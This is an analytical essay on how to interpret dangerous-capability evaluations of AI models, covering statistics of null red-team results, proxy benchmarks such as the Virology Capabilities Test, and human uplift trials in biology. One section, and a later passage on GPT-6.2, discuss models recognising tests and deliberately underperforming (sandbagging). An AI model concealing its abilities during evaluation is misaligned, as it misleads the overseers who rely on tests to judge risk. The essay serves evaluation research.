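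Most real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.1, the usual correction for grouped questions makes the 300 runs equivalent to about 125 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 2.4%. Kaur considers this correction a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to differ between groups. Both methods need an estimate of the correlation, which the tester can't get from a clean result because 300 identical outcomes contain no variation to measure. The tester has to take an estimate from an easier test or assume a pessimistic one.

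Reports can also leave it unclear what counts as a run. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. On one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant because users receive responses, but it can't be calculated.

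Expert red teaming creates a bigger problem, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one in light of the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what worked the first time. A report that counts each message as a trial could make one failed campaign look like a hundred independent failures. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for developers to misuse the mathematics in their own favour.

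Independent runs in one environment aren't enough if the claim covers several. For example, 299 runs without a success against one operating system can't exclude a 1% success rate against another. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML paper, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when a finite set of tests can certify a capability across several environments. The number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

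Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test is sound for the situation it describes. To apply it to a dangerous-capability test, evaluators need a list of the distinct tasks and the number of attempts at each, as well as the total number of runs.

### How much a result should change the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another, whereas an upper bound shows only which rates the result can exclude. The ratio is the probability of the result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a large ratio is evidence for the capability, and a ratio near zero is evidence against it.

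Suppose a red team finds a certain capability in 20% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 0.1% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.001, or 200, for a finding and 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8, for a clean result. Starting from even odds, a finding raises the probability of the capability to 99.5%, while a clean result lowers it only to 44%. A clean result is much weaker evidence because the red team misses most of the models that have the capability.

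Kaur draws a sharper contrast, giving a finding a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false finding, and a clean result a ratio of about 1. The same test can't produce both ratios. A finding has a ratio of 1/ε only if the red team always finds the capability when it exists, and in that case a clean result would be overwhelming evidence of absence. The asymmetry is real, but its size depends on how often the test misses the capability.

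The balance can shift when the question is how often a model does something, rather than whether it can do it at all. Kaur compares a higher rate of harmful answers with one half as large. AdvBench, a public test set, contains 520 harmful requests, and Kaur's formula gives these ratios for a test of that size:

| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
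| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When harmful answers are rare, a clean result (no harmful answers) barely changes the odds that the higher of the two compared rates is the true one, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles them. When harmful answers are more common, a clean result is the stronger evidence. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. When it is 0.2%, a clean result divides the odds by 1.7, and one harmful answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

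Kaur's headline example uses the 1% row, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single harmful answer. The choice is slightly confusing because both results in that row favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, and one with a 0.5% rate should give between two and three, so a single harmful answer fits the lower rate better. Kaur acknowledges this reversal, which starts at about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs a harmful answer that favours the higher rate only between 0.13% and 0.27%, a much narrower range than the headline example suggests.

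A harmful answer is still not good news. A single answer may show beyond doubt that a model can produce something dangerous, even if it is also evidence that the model does so less often than the tester feared.

Larger question sets become impractical for very rare behaviour. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because the real rates are mostly unknown.

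A better test procedure can provide more evidence than a larger one. In another of Kaur's examples, with invented rates, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A fixed question set that had to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures divide the odds by less than eight. Judging a red team's failures therefore requires knowing its success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

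Testers can estimate how often a procedure finds a capability by trying it on a positive control, a model they know to have the capability. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often the procedure succeeds on them. Testing on positive controls partly answers Barnett and Thiergart. A failure can be strong evidence that a capability is absent if the same procedure nearly always works on models that have it, although it can't prove absence. But positive controls probably make the procedure look more reliable than it is. Testers know that a control has the capability because someone has already elicited it, whereas the model they are worried about may have a capability that nobody has managed to elicit.

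### Null results when a model may recognise the test

Models may recognise a test and behave differently than they would in real use. A failure could therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that it has the capability and failed on purpose.

Suppose the question is whether a model succeeds 1% of the time or never. Without test recognition, 299 clean runs have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would recognise the whole test and fail every run. The probability of a clean result from a capable model becomes

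0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

The evidence is nearly three times weaker, and more runs can't fully restore its strength. Even a million clean runs would leave the ratio at 0.10, because they can't rule out a model that deliberately fails every one. Kaur argues more generally that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much any number of tests can reveal together. Adding another kind of test helps only if the model is less likely to recognise it.

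Positive controls don't solve this problem if the control model doesn't try to hide the capability. The procedure will find the capability more often in that model than in one that tries to hide it, so the null result will look stronger than it is. Evaluators also can't use the clean runs to check the 10% figure, because a model that hides the capability and a model that lacks it produce the same record.

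The possibility of concealment only slightly weakens a success as evidence. The same 10% chance of concealment would lower the ratio for the red team's finding from 200 to 180.

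## Whether a proxy task stands for the dangerous task

If a model reliably passes a test without leaked questions and without concealing any ability, it can do the proxy task. Whether it could also do the dangerous task, or help someone else do it, depends on how the two tasks are related, and testers can't simply run the dangerous task to find out.

Psychologists have long had a similar problem. Nobody can observe a personality trait directly, so they rely on questionnaires and check in several ways whether the answers reflect the trait. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply these checks to AI benchmarks. Four of them bear on dangerous-capability tests:

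- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important aspects of the thing that the testers want to measure.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with scores on other tests of similar things.
- Discriminant validity: scores agree much less with tests of different things.
- Predictive validity: scores predict how well the test-taker will do later, outside the test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

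The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) does well on some of these checks and badly on others. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it to measure how well AI models troubleshoot virology experiments. Many questions include an image, and many draw on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. The questions are meant to be practical, with answers that nobody could find online.

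*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, according to Götting and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025. The experts' scores look low partly because test-takers must pick out every true statement from a list and get no credit for a partly correct selection. The full benchmark has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model. Experts averaged 21.1% on the other 107.

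The VCT has good content validity for only one part of the work. It leaves out manual skill, obtaining materials and equipment, and long procedures in which an early mistake ruins the later steps. Each question also describes the problem neatly, whereas a person in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material too, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

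Results on related tests provide some evidence of convergent validity. SecureBio found that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 56.2% on a related test of molecular biology methods, higher than every human expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* likewise describes that model as highly capable across all of the organisation's biology benchmarks. But SecureBio chose these tests, and some of the agreement may come from a shared style of question.

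Discriminant validity is harder to establish, because a model that improves at virology questions has usually improved at mathematics and programming as well. Willingness to answer can also affect the score. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biologists that has identical weights but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3% on another test of hazardous biological knowledge. Because the weights are identical, the 15-point gap reflects a difference in refusals rather than in knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers. For Rosalind this was 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80%.

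To check predictive validity, testers would have to see whether people who get better VCT answers, alone or with a model, also get better results in a laboratory. The Active Site trial came closest to doing this, and its result weakens the case for inferring practical help from benchmark scores.

### How often anyone checks

Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of validity across the field. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 specialists then reviewed those papers.

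| What the benchmark's paper included | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% is generous, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Nearly half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Many authors also used whatever questions were at hand, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles harder numbers.

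These counts are somewhat rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review covers conference papers, so it also leaves out most of the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities.

Counting good practices doesn't measure how valid any one benchmark is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to estimate this from the scores themselves. Psychologists do something similar with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why people's scores on many tests rise and fall together. Applied to AI models, it mostly rediscovers their size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Computer scientists have a rival method that predicts scores from trends in model size, but it ignores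 measurement error and therefore fits some of the noise. Kearns combines them:

model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, plus measurement error

In this model, size can raise every capability but no longer counts as one. Kearns fitted the model to scores from a public leaderboard. It explained those scores better than factor analysis did, and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the rival method did.

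This method could help with discriminant validity, since it might show whether a VCT score reflects anything beyond general improvement. It can't do much for predictive validity, because it only relates tests to one another. If every biology benchmark leaves out manual skill, the capability extracted from them will too.

### A medical proxy that failed

In one well-documented medical case, a proxy predicted the real outcome and still misled people. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats, hoping to prevent deaths.

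The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that hope. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats, so the proxy had already improved in everyone who took part. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on a drug died that way, against 16 on placebo.

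The usual explanation is that the irregular beats were largely a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs removed the beats without repairing the damage, and they could also provoke fatal rhythms. The beats predicted death in patients who took no drug, but that did not show what would happen when a drug changed them.

A virologist's score on a troubleshooting test such as the VCT may be quite a good predictor of her success at the bench, but a model's score could be a worse predictor of what a novice can do with its help. A virologist who does well probably learned the answers over years of laboratory work, which also gave her manual skill, access to equipment and colleagues to ask. A model gets its score from training, and a novice who consults it gets the answers but not the other things that come with those years of work.

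The analogy is imperfect because the heart drugs made patients worse, while better troubleshooting advice probably won't make novices worse at virology on average. If the proxy fails, it is more likely that scores will rise a lot while results in the laboratory change little.

### What has to hold

The statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), gave a strict condition for a good surrogate. Once someone knows the value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment produced it should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

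P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

The heart drugs failed this condition because patients who took them died much more often than their improved heartbeats would have predicted. With an AI test, the "treatment" is a person's access to the model. A version of the condition that testers could check has several parts:

- Better scores go with better real results, among people for whom testers have observed both.
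- When access to a model raises someone's score, the real result improves about as much as it would if she had raised the score by studying.
- The model doesn't affect the result in some way the proxy misses. For example, confident bad advice could waste a month, or the model could suggest a method that makes the tested skill unnecessary.
- The relationship still holds for the dangerous task, and at higher scores than anyone has checked.

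The usual evidence for a test like the VCT is its expert authors and expert baselines, which show that the questions are relevant and difficult but don't establish any of the four. The Active Site trial provides some evidence on the second, for basic laboratory work and models from mid-2025. Red teamers may find examples of the third, but too few to estimate how common they are. Nobody can observe the fourth directly.

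When the real task is harmless, developers can test it as well as the proxy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes computer-based tests of protein design, followed by laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets. This check was imperfect because specialised biology models supplied some of the protein sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

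Proxies also tend to become less reliable when people optimise for them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this as a problem common to benchmarks and the reward signals used in training. They distinguish several ways this can happen, including a causal one, where someone changes a measure that doesn't itself produce the outcome, as seems to have happened with the heart drugs. But they warn against inferring the cause from the failure alone. If a model's VCT score rises faster than its practical skill, the model may have been trained on similar questions, or the test may never have covered practical skill.

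### Epoch AI's critique of biology tests

Ho and Berg wrote their critique for Epoch AI in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg asked whether the tests that eight developers used could support such conclusions.

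Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the other two benchmarks in common use. One of those has a section in which the model looks for an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but an attacker could just look up the correct version. The other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, often reads like a science quiz. Models had nearly saturated both.

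Other kinds of test were hard to judge because developers disclosed so little. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the eight developers had published nothing about biology tests.

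The tests also didn't resolve two objections from sceptics. One is that making a weapon takes physical skill that people learn only by practice, which a written test can't measure. The other is that making a weapon takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg weren't sure how strong either objection is. Virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

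They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in acting. The conclusions are consistent because Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger.

### One proxy, two burdens of proof

The VCT can be better for ruling out than for ruling in, because troubleshooting is only one step among many. OpenAI makes the general point in its account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, where it writes that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If every step is necessary, the chance of finishing the whole job can't be higher than the chance of getting past the hardest step:

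P(whole job) ≤ smallest P(step)

Suppose a job has five necessary steps and the proxy measures one of them. If novices with the model get past that step 5% of the time, they'll finish the job at most 5% of the time, however easy the other steps are. So a proxy that omits most of the job can still be good for ruling out a dangerous capability.

If a better model raises success on the tested step to 90%, the upper limit on success at the whole job also rises to 90%, which rules out very little. Assume the steps are independent. If novices have a 30% chance at each of the other four steps, they finish the job 0.7% of the time. If they have a 95% chance at each, they finish it 73% of the time. The proxy score is 90% in both cases, so a tester can't use it to distinguish them.

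Likelihood ratios also show that failing a proxy can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 98% of models that could get a novice through the dangerous task would pass the proxy, and so would 80% of models that couldn't. A fail then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, which divides the odds that the model is dangerous by ten. A pass has a ratio of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, which hardly changes those odds. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too, and the ratio for a pass gets even closer to 1.

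A proxy can rule in a dangerous capability only if models without the capability almost never pass. A simulation of the complete job might be demanding enough, but many dangerous models could fail it too. If 30% of dangerous models and 1% of the others pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 30, while a fail reduces them by only about 30%.

A low score on a proxy test helps rule out dangerous help from a model only if the actor would need the model for the tested step. An expert can do his own troubleshooting, so a model that fails the VCT might still help him with something else. A novice might also get troubleshooting help from someone she knows. A low VCT score is therefore reassuring mainly about novices working alone.

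It's also unclear how low a score would have to be to rule out useful help. Expert virologists average about 22% on the VCT, and they can presumably do virology, so a high score evidently isn't necessary for the work. This may be because people in a laboratory can try one explanation after another until something works. A model that scored 20% would be close to the experts, so its score would offer little reassurance. A developer would need a score well below the experts' average, preferably with the model allowed several attempts.

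### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims. A claim that an existing model is safe rests on at least three: the developer has thought of every relevant threat, a model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and the testers have elicited the model's full abilities. Claims about future models need at least seven assumptions. One is that a dangerous capability can't appear without some milder capability that testers could spot first. Another is that the gap between the two, measured in training compute, is wide enough for training to be stopped in time.

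Independent experts would review the justifications, and developers with inadequate justifications would have to halt. Barnett and Thiergart think the three assumptions about existing models could perhaps be justified for misuse, if evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no current way to justify these assumptions for an AI system acting on its own.

For the VCT, the second assumption might be that a novice can't finish the job without solving problems like those in the test, that she has nobody else to solve them, and that a model below a stated score can't solve them for her. A virologist who disagreed would know which part to dispute. The proposal's main difficulty is that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, so a strict regulator might have to halt a great deal of development immediately. The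 proposal is also one-sided, because it doesn't require a developer that restricts a model over a high score to justify the assumption that the score indicates danger.

### New biology proxies for GPT-6.2

OpenAI tested GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, on several new proxy tasks that cover some of what the VCT leaves out. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of these tasks in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

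In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent and build methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how accurate each method is on results the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. The rationale is that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Relying on the benchmark for this means inferring general creativity from skill at inventing prediction methods, and then inferring a threat from that creativity. But a model could invent excellent methods without ever producing a dangerous idea, and having such an idea doesn't require that skill. EUREKA-Bench is therefore weak evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and OpenAI reasonably calls it exploratory.

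Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The answers are 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen them in training. Unlike the VCT, Bio-Probe checks the model's predictions directly against real laboratory research. But 21 results is a very small sample, especially if those from the same academic resemble one another.

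Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model on long sequences of work in a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments and recovered from mistakes without human guidance. This test covers much more of the job than a set of questions can. However, the simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, so the test can't resolve the objection about access to equipment. OpenAI also hasn't yet set a threshold for a worrying result.

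In the exercise closest to the real concern, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to elicit ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without its usual restrictions. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model by trying hard.

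These tests gave conflicting results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold, while Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. His best guess is that the model detected it was being tested and held back. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

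Low convergent validity would explain the same results, because the tests may measure different abilities. A model could get better at managing a long simulated experiment without getting any better at answering biology questions. Anyone who suspects sandbagging also has to explain why the model didn't hold back in Sequitur's simulation. Running all the tests on several earlier models could help. If their scores rose together from one model to the next, the divergence now would be more reason to suspect sandbagging.

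### Mapping the distance between tasks

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic way to choose proxies. Researchers would describe each task along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then check whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks within a set distance of it. Only a proxy that passed this check could support conclusions about a more distant, dangerous task.

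The suggested pass mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on tasks left out of the fitting. This isn't very demanding, because at 0.25 the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than if the researchers guessed the average every time. The dangerous task is also always outside the range of tasks they have checked, so predicting performance on it is still an extrapolation.

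Irregular heartbeats, the proxy in the heart trial, might have passed a check of this kind because they predicted death among untreated patients. A check on an AI proxy would therefore have to include people with and without access to a model, to test whether real performance also changes when access to the model changes proxy scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest something along these lines for forecasting, with a regression that estimates a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

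uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + …

Researchers would estimate the β values from past trials with human participants. In medicine, too, the best evidence for a surrogate comes from many trials in which both the surrogate and the real outcome changed. Getting enough trials is difficult because a regression on five benchmarks needs many more than five data points. Each combination of trial and model supplies only one, and each trial can take months to plan, run and analyse.

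## Whether access to the model changes what people can do

Predicting uplift from benchmark scores requires trials that have measured uplift directly. Two such studies were published in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In one, novices with AI models were no more likely than those without to finish a long laboratory task. In the other, novices with AI models were more than three times as accurate as those without on computer-based biology tasks.

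### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Suppose a novice grows a cell culture with a model's help. The model made the difference only if she would have failed without it. Her uplift is therefore the difference between two possible outcomes for the same person:

uplift = Y(with the model) − Y(without the model)

If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, her uplift is 1 when she succeeds only with the model, 0 when the model makes no difference, and −1 when its bad advice makes her fail at a job she would otherwise have finished. Nobody can observe her outcome both with and without the model, because she can make only one first attempt.

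Researchers can still estimate a group's average uplift by randomly assigning who gets the model and comparing the two groups' success rates. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else. If people chose for themselves, the ones who picked the model might be keener or more experienced, and might have done better even without it.

An average doesn't show how many people the model affected. Equal success rates with and without access could mean that the model made no difference to anyone, or that it helped as many people succeed as it caused to fail.

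The answer also depends on what people have in place of the model. Suppose 6% of novices can do a job with the internet alone, 9% if they also have last year's model, 10% if they have the new model instead, and 15% if they can ask an experienced colleague. The new model adds four percentage points over the internet alone and one over last year's model, and it helps less than the colleague does. A developer deciding on a release may care most about the one point, since last year's model is already available. But five releases that each add one point add five in total, even though no single comparison would look alarming. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework, avoids this problem.

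### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Active Site trial, which compared 77 novices who had AI models and the internet with 76 who had only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Nobody gave them instructions, so they had to work out what to do and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results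 didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks made up a core sequence, which stands for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gives these completion rates in its own summary of the trial:

| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
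| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The researchers chose the last row as their main outcome before the trial began. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

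The gap in cell culture was close to statistically significant (p = 0.059). It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the people who had attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025), and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. These results are suggestive at most, because leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and with four independent tasks the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

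Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. If each step were a fair coin toss, the AI group would lead on at least 21 about once in 180,000 tries. But the same people attempted all the steps, and they had to complete the earlier steps in a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carried over. A better analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. In that analysis, the probability that access helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

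Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allows for differences in people's skill and uses results from every task to help estimate the effect on each. They estimated that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result only by coincidence. This estimate uses much more of the data than one based only on the nine people who finished the core sequence. However, they added the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another.

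### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high, and the trial had much less statistical power than planned because so few people finished.

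Even if access to the model had doubled people's chance of finishing, the trial would probably have found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues put its power at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 (odds are successes divided by failures), which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% in the AI group. For an exact doubling of the rate, to 13%, the usual approximation gives a power of about 40%, and the exact test that the trial used would have somewhat less. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 to reach significance.

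The interval is more informative than the test. At its lower end, access cuts a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter, and at its upper end, access multiplies that chance by 2.6. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a tripling. It is also weak evidence against a doubling, because by a rough calculation the result is two to three times as likely if access has no effect as if it doubles the chance of finishing.

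The trial rules out more when the effect is measured in percentage points than when it is measured as a ratio. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 points. This excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected, but the interval for the risk ratio includes the 2.25 they predicted. The two scales can give different answers because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is fair if "substantially" means around 15 points. However, the trial does not rule out that the models doubled a small chance of completion.

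### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions on six of the sets, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single programming or design task, either with or without models.

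Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a factor of about 3.4. The figures fit together only if 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives

(5 / 95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

and odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. If accuracy itself had risen by a factor of 4.16, it would have reached 21%. The mistake is small here because accuracy started so low. From a starting point of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

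Novices scored much higher with access to models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, above the experts' average of about 22%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's, though. The ten participants alternated between working with and without the models, in a fixed order instead of a random one. What they learned on one question could carry over to the next, and a few found some of the published questions online.

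The models didn't help on a long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. All the participants had received the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what the models could add, since nobody had to search for the right source.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier and much smaller study. Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

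On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Even if four of the five people with o1 had finished on the first attempt, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

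The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This stopped with o1, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

### Explaining the gap between the two larger studies

Low statistical power probably does not explain the whole gap between the laboratory trial and the computer tasks. The odds ratio was 0.78 for the core sequence in the laboratory trial and 4.16 on the computer tasks. These estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart, and two studies of the same effect would rarely differ that much by chance. The comparison is rough, however, because the study designs differ so much.

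Refusals are an unlikely cause. The laboratory group used models without safety filters, and about 90% of the computer group showed no sign of trouble with their models' safeguards.

The two studies probably got different results mainly because they measured different outcomes. In the computer study, novices could paste a well-formed question into a model and get full credit for copying a correct answer. Their scores therefore depended heavily on the model's own score, so a large gain partly repeats what the benchmark had already shown. In the laboratory study, novices had to work out what to ask, judge the reply and carry out the advice.

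The obstacles went beyond manual skill. The AI group did worse than the internet group only on DNA assembly, which involves a lot of planning that people can do at a computer, such as choosing the right fragments and materials. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. The AI group had its largest lead in cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill.

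Many novices also used the models badly. On one set of molecular biology questions in the computer study, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could analyze images.

If poor use of the models were the explanation, heavier users might have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimate was very uncertain and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Still, poor use can't explain the whole gap between the studies, because novices working at a computer also used the models badly and improved a great deal.

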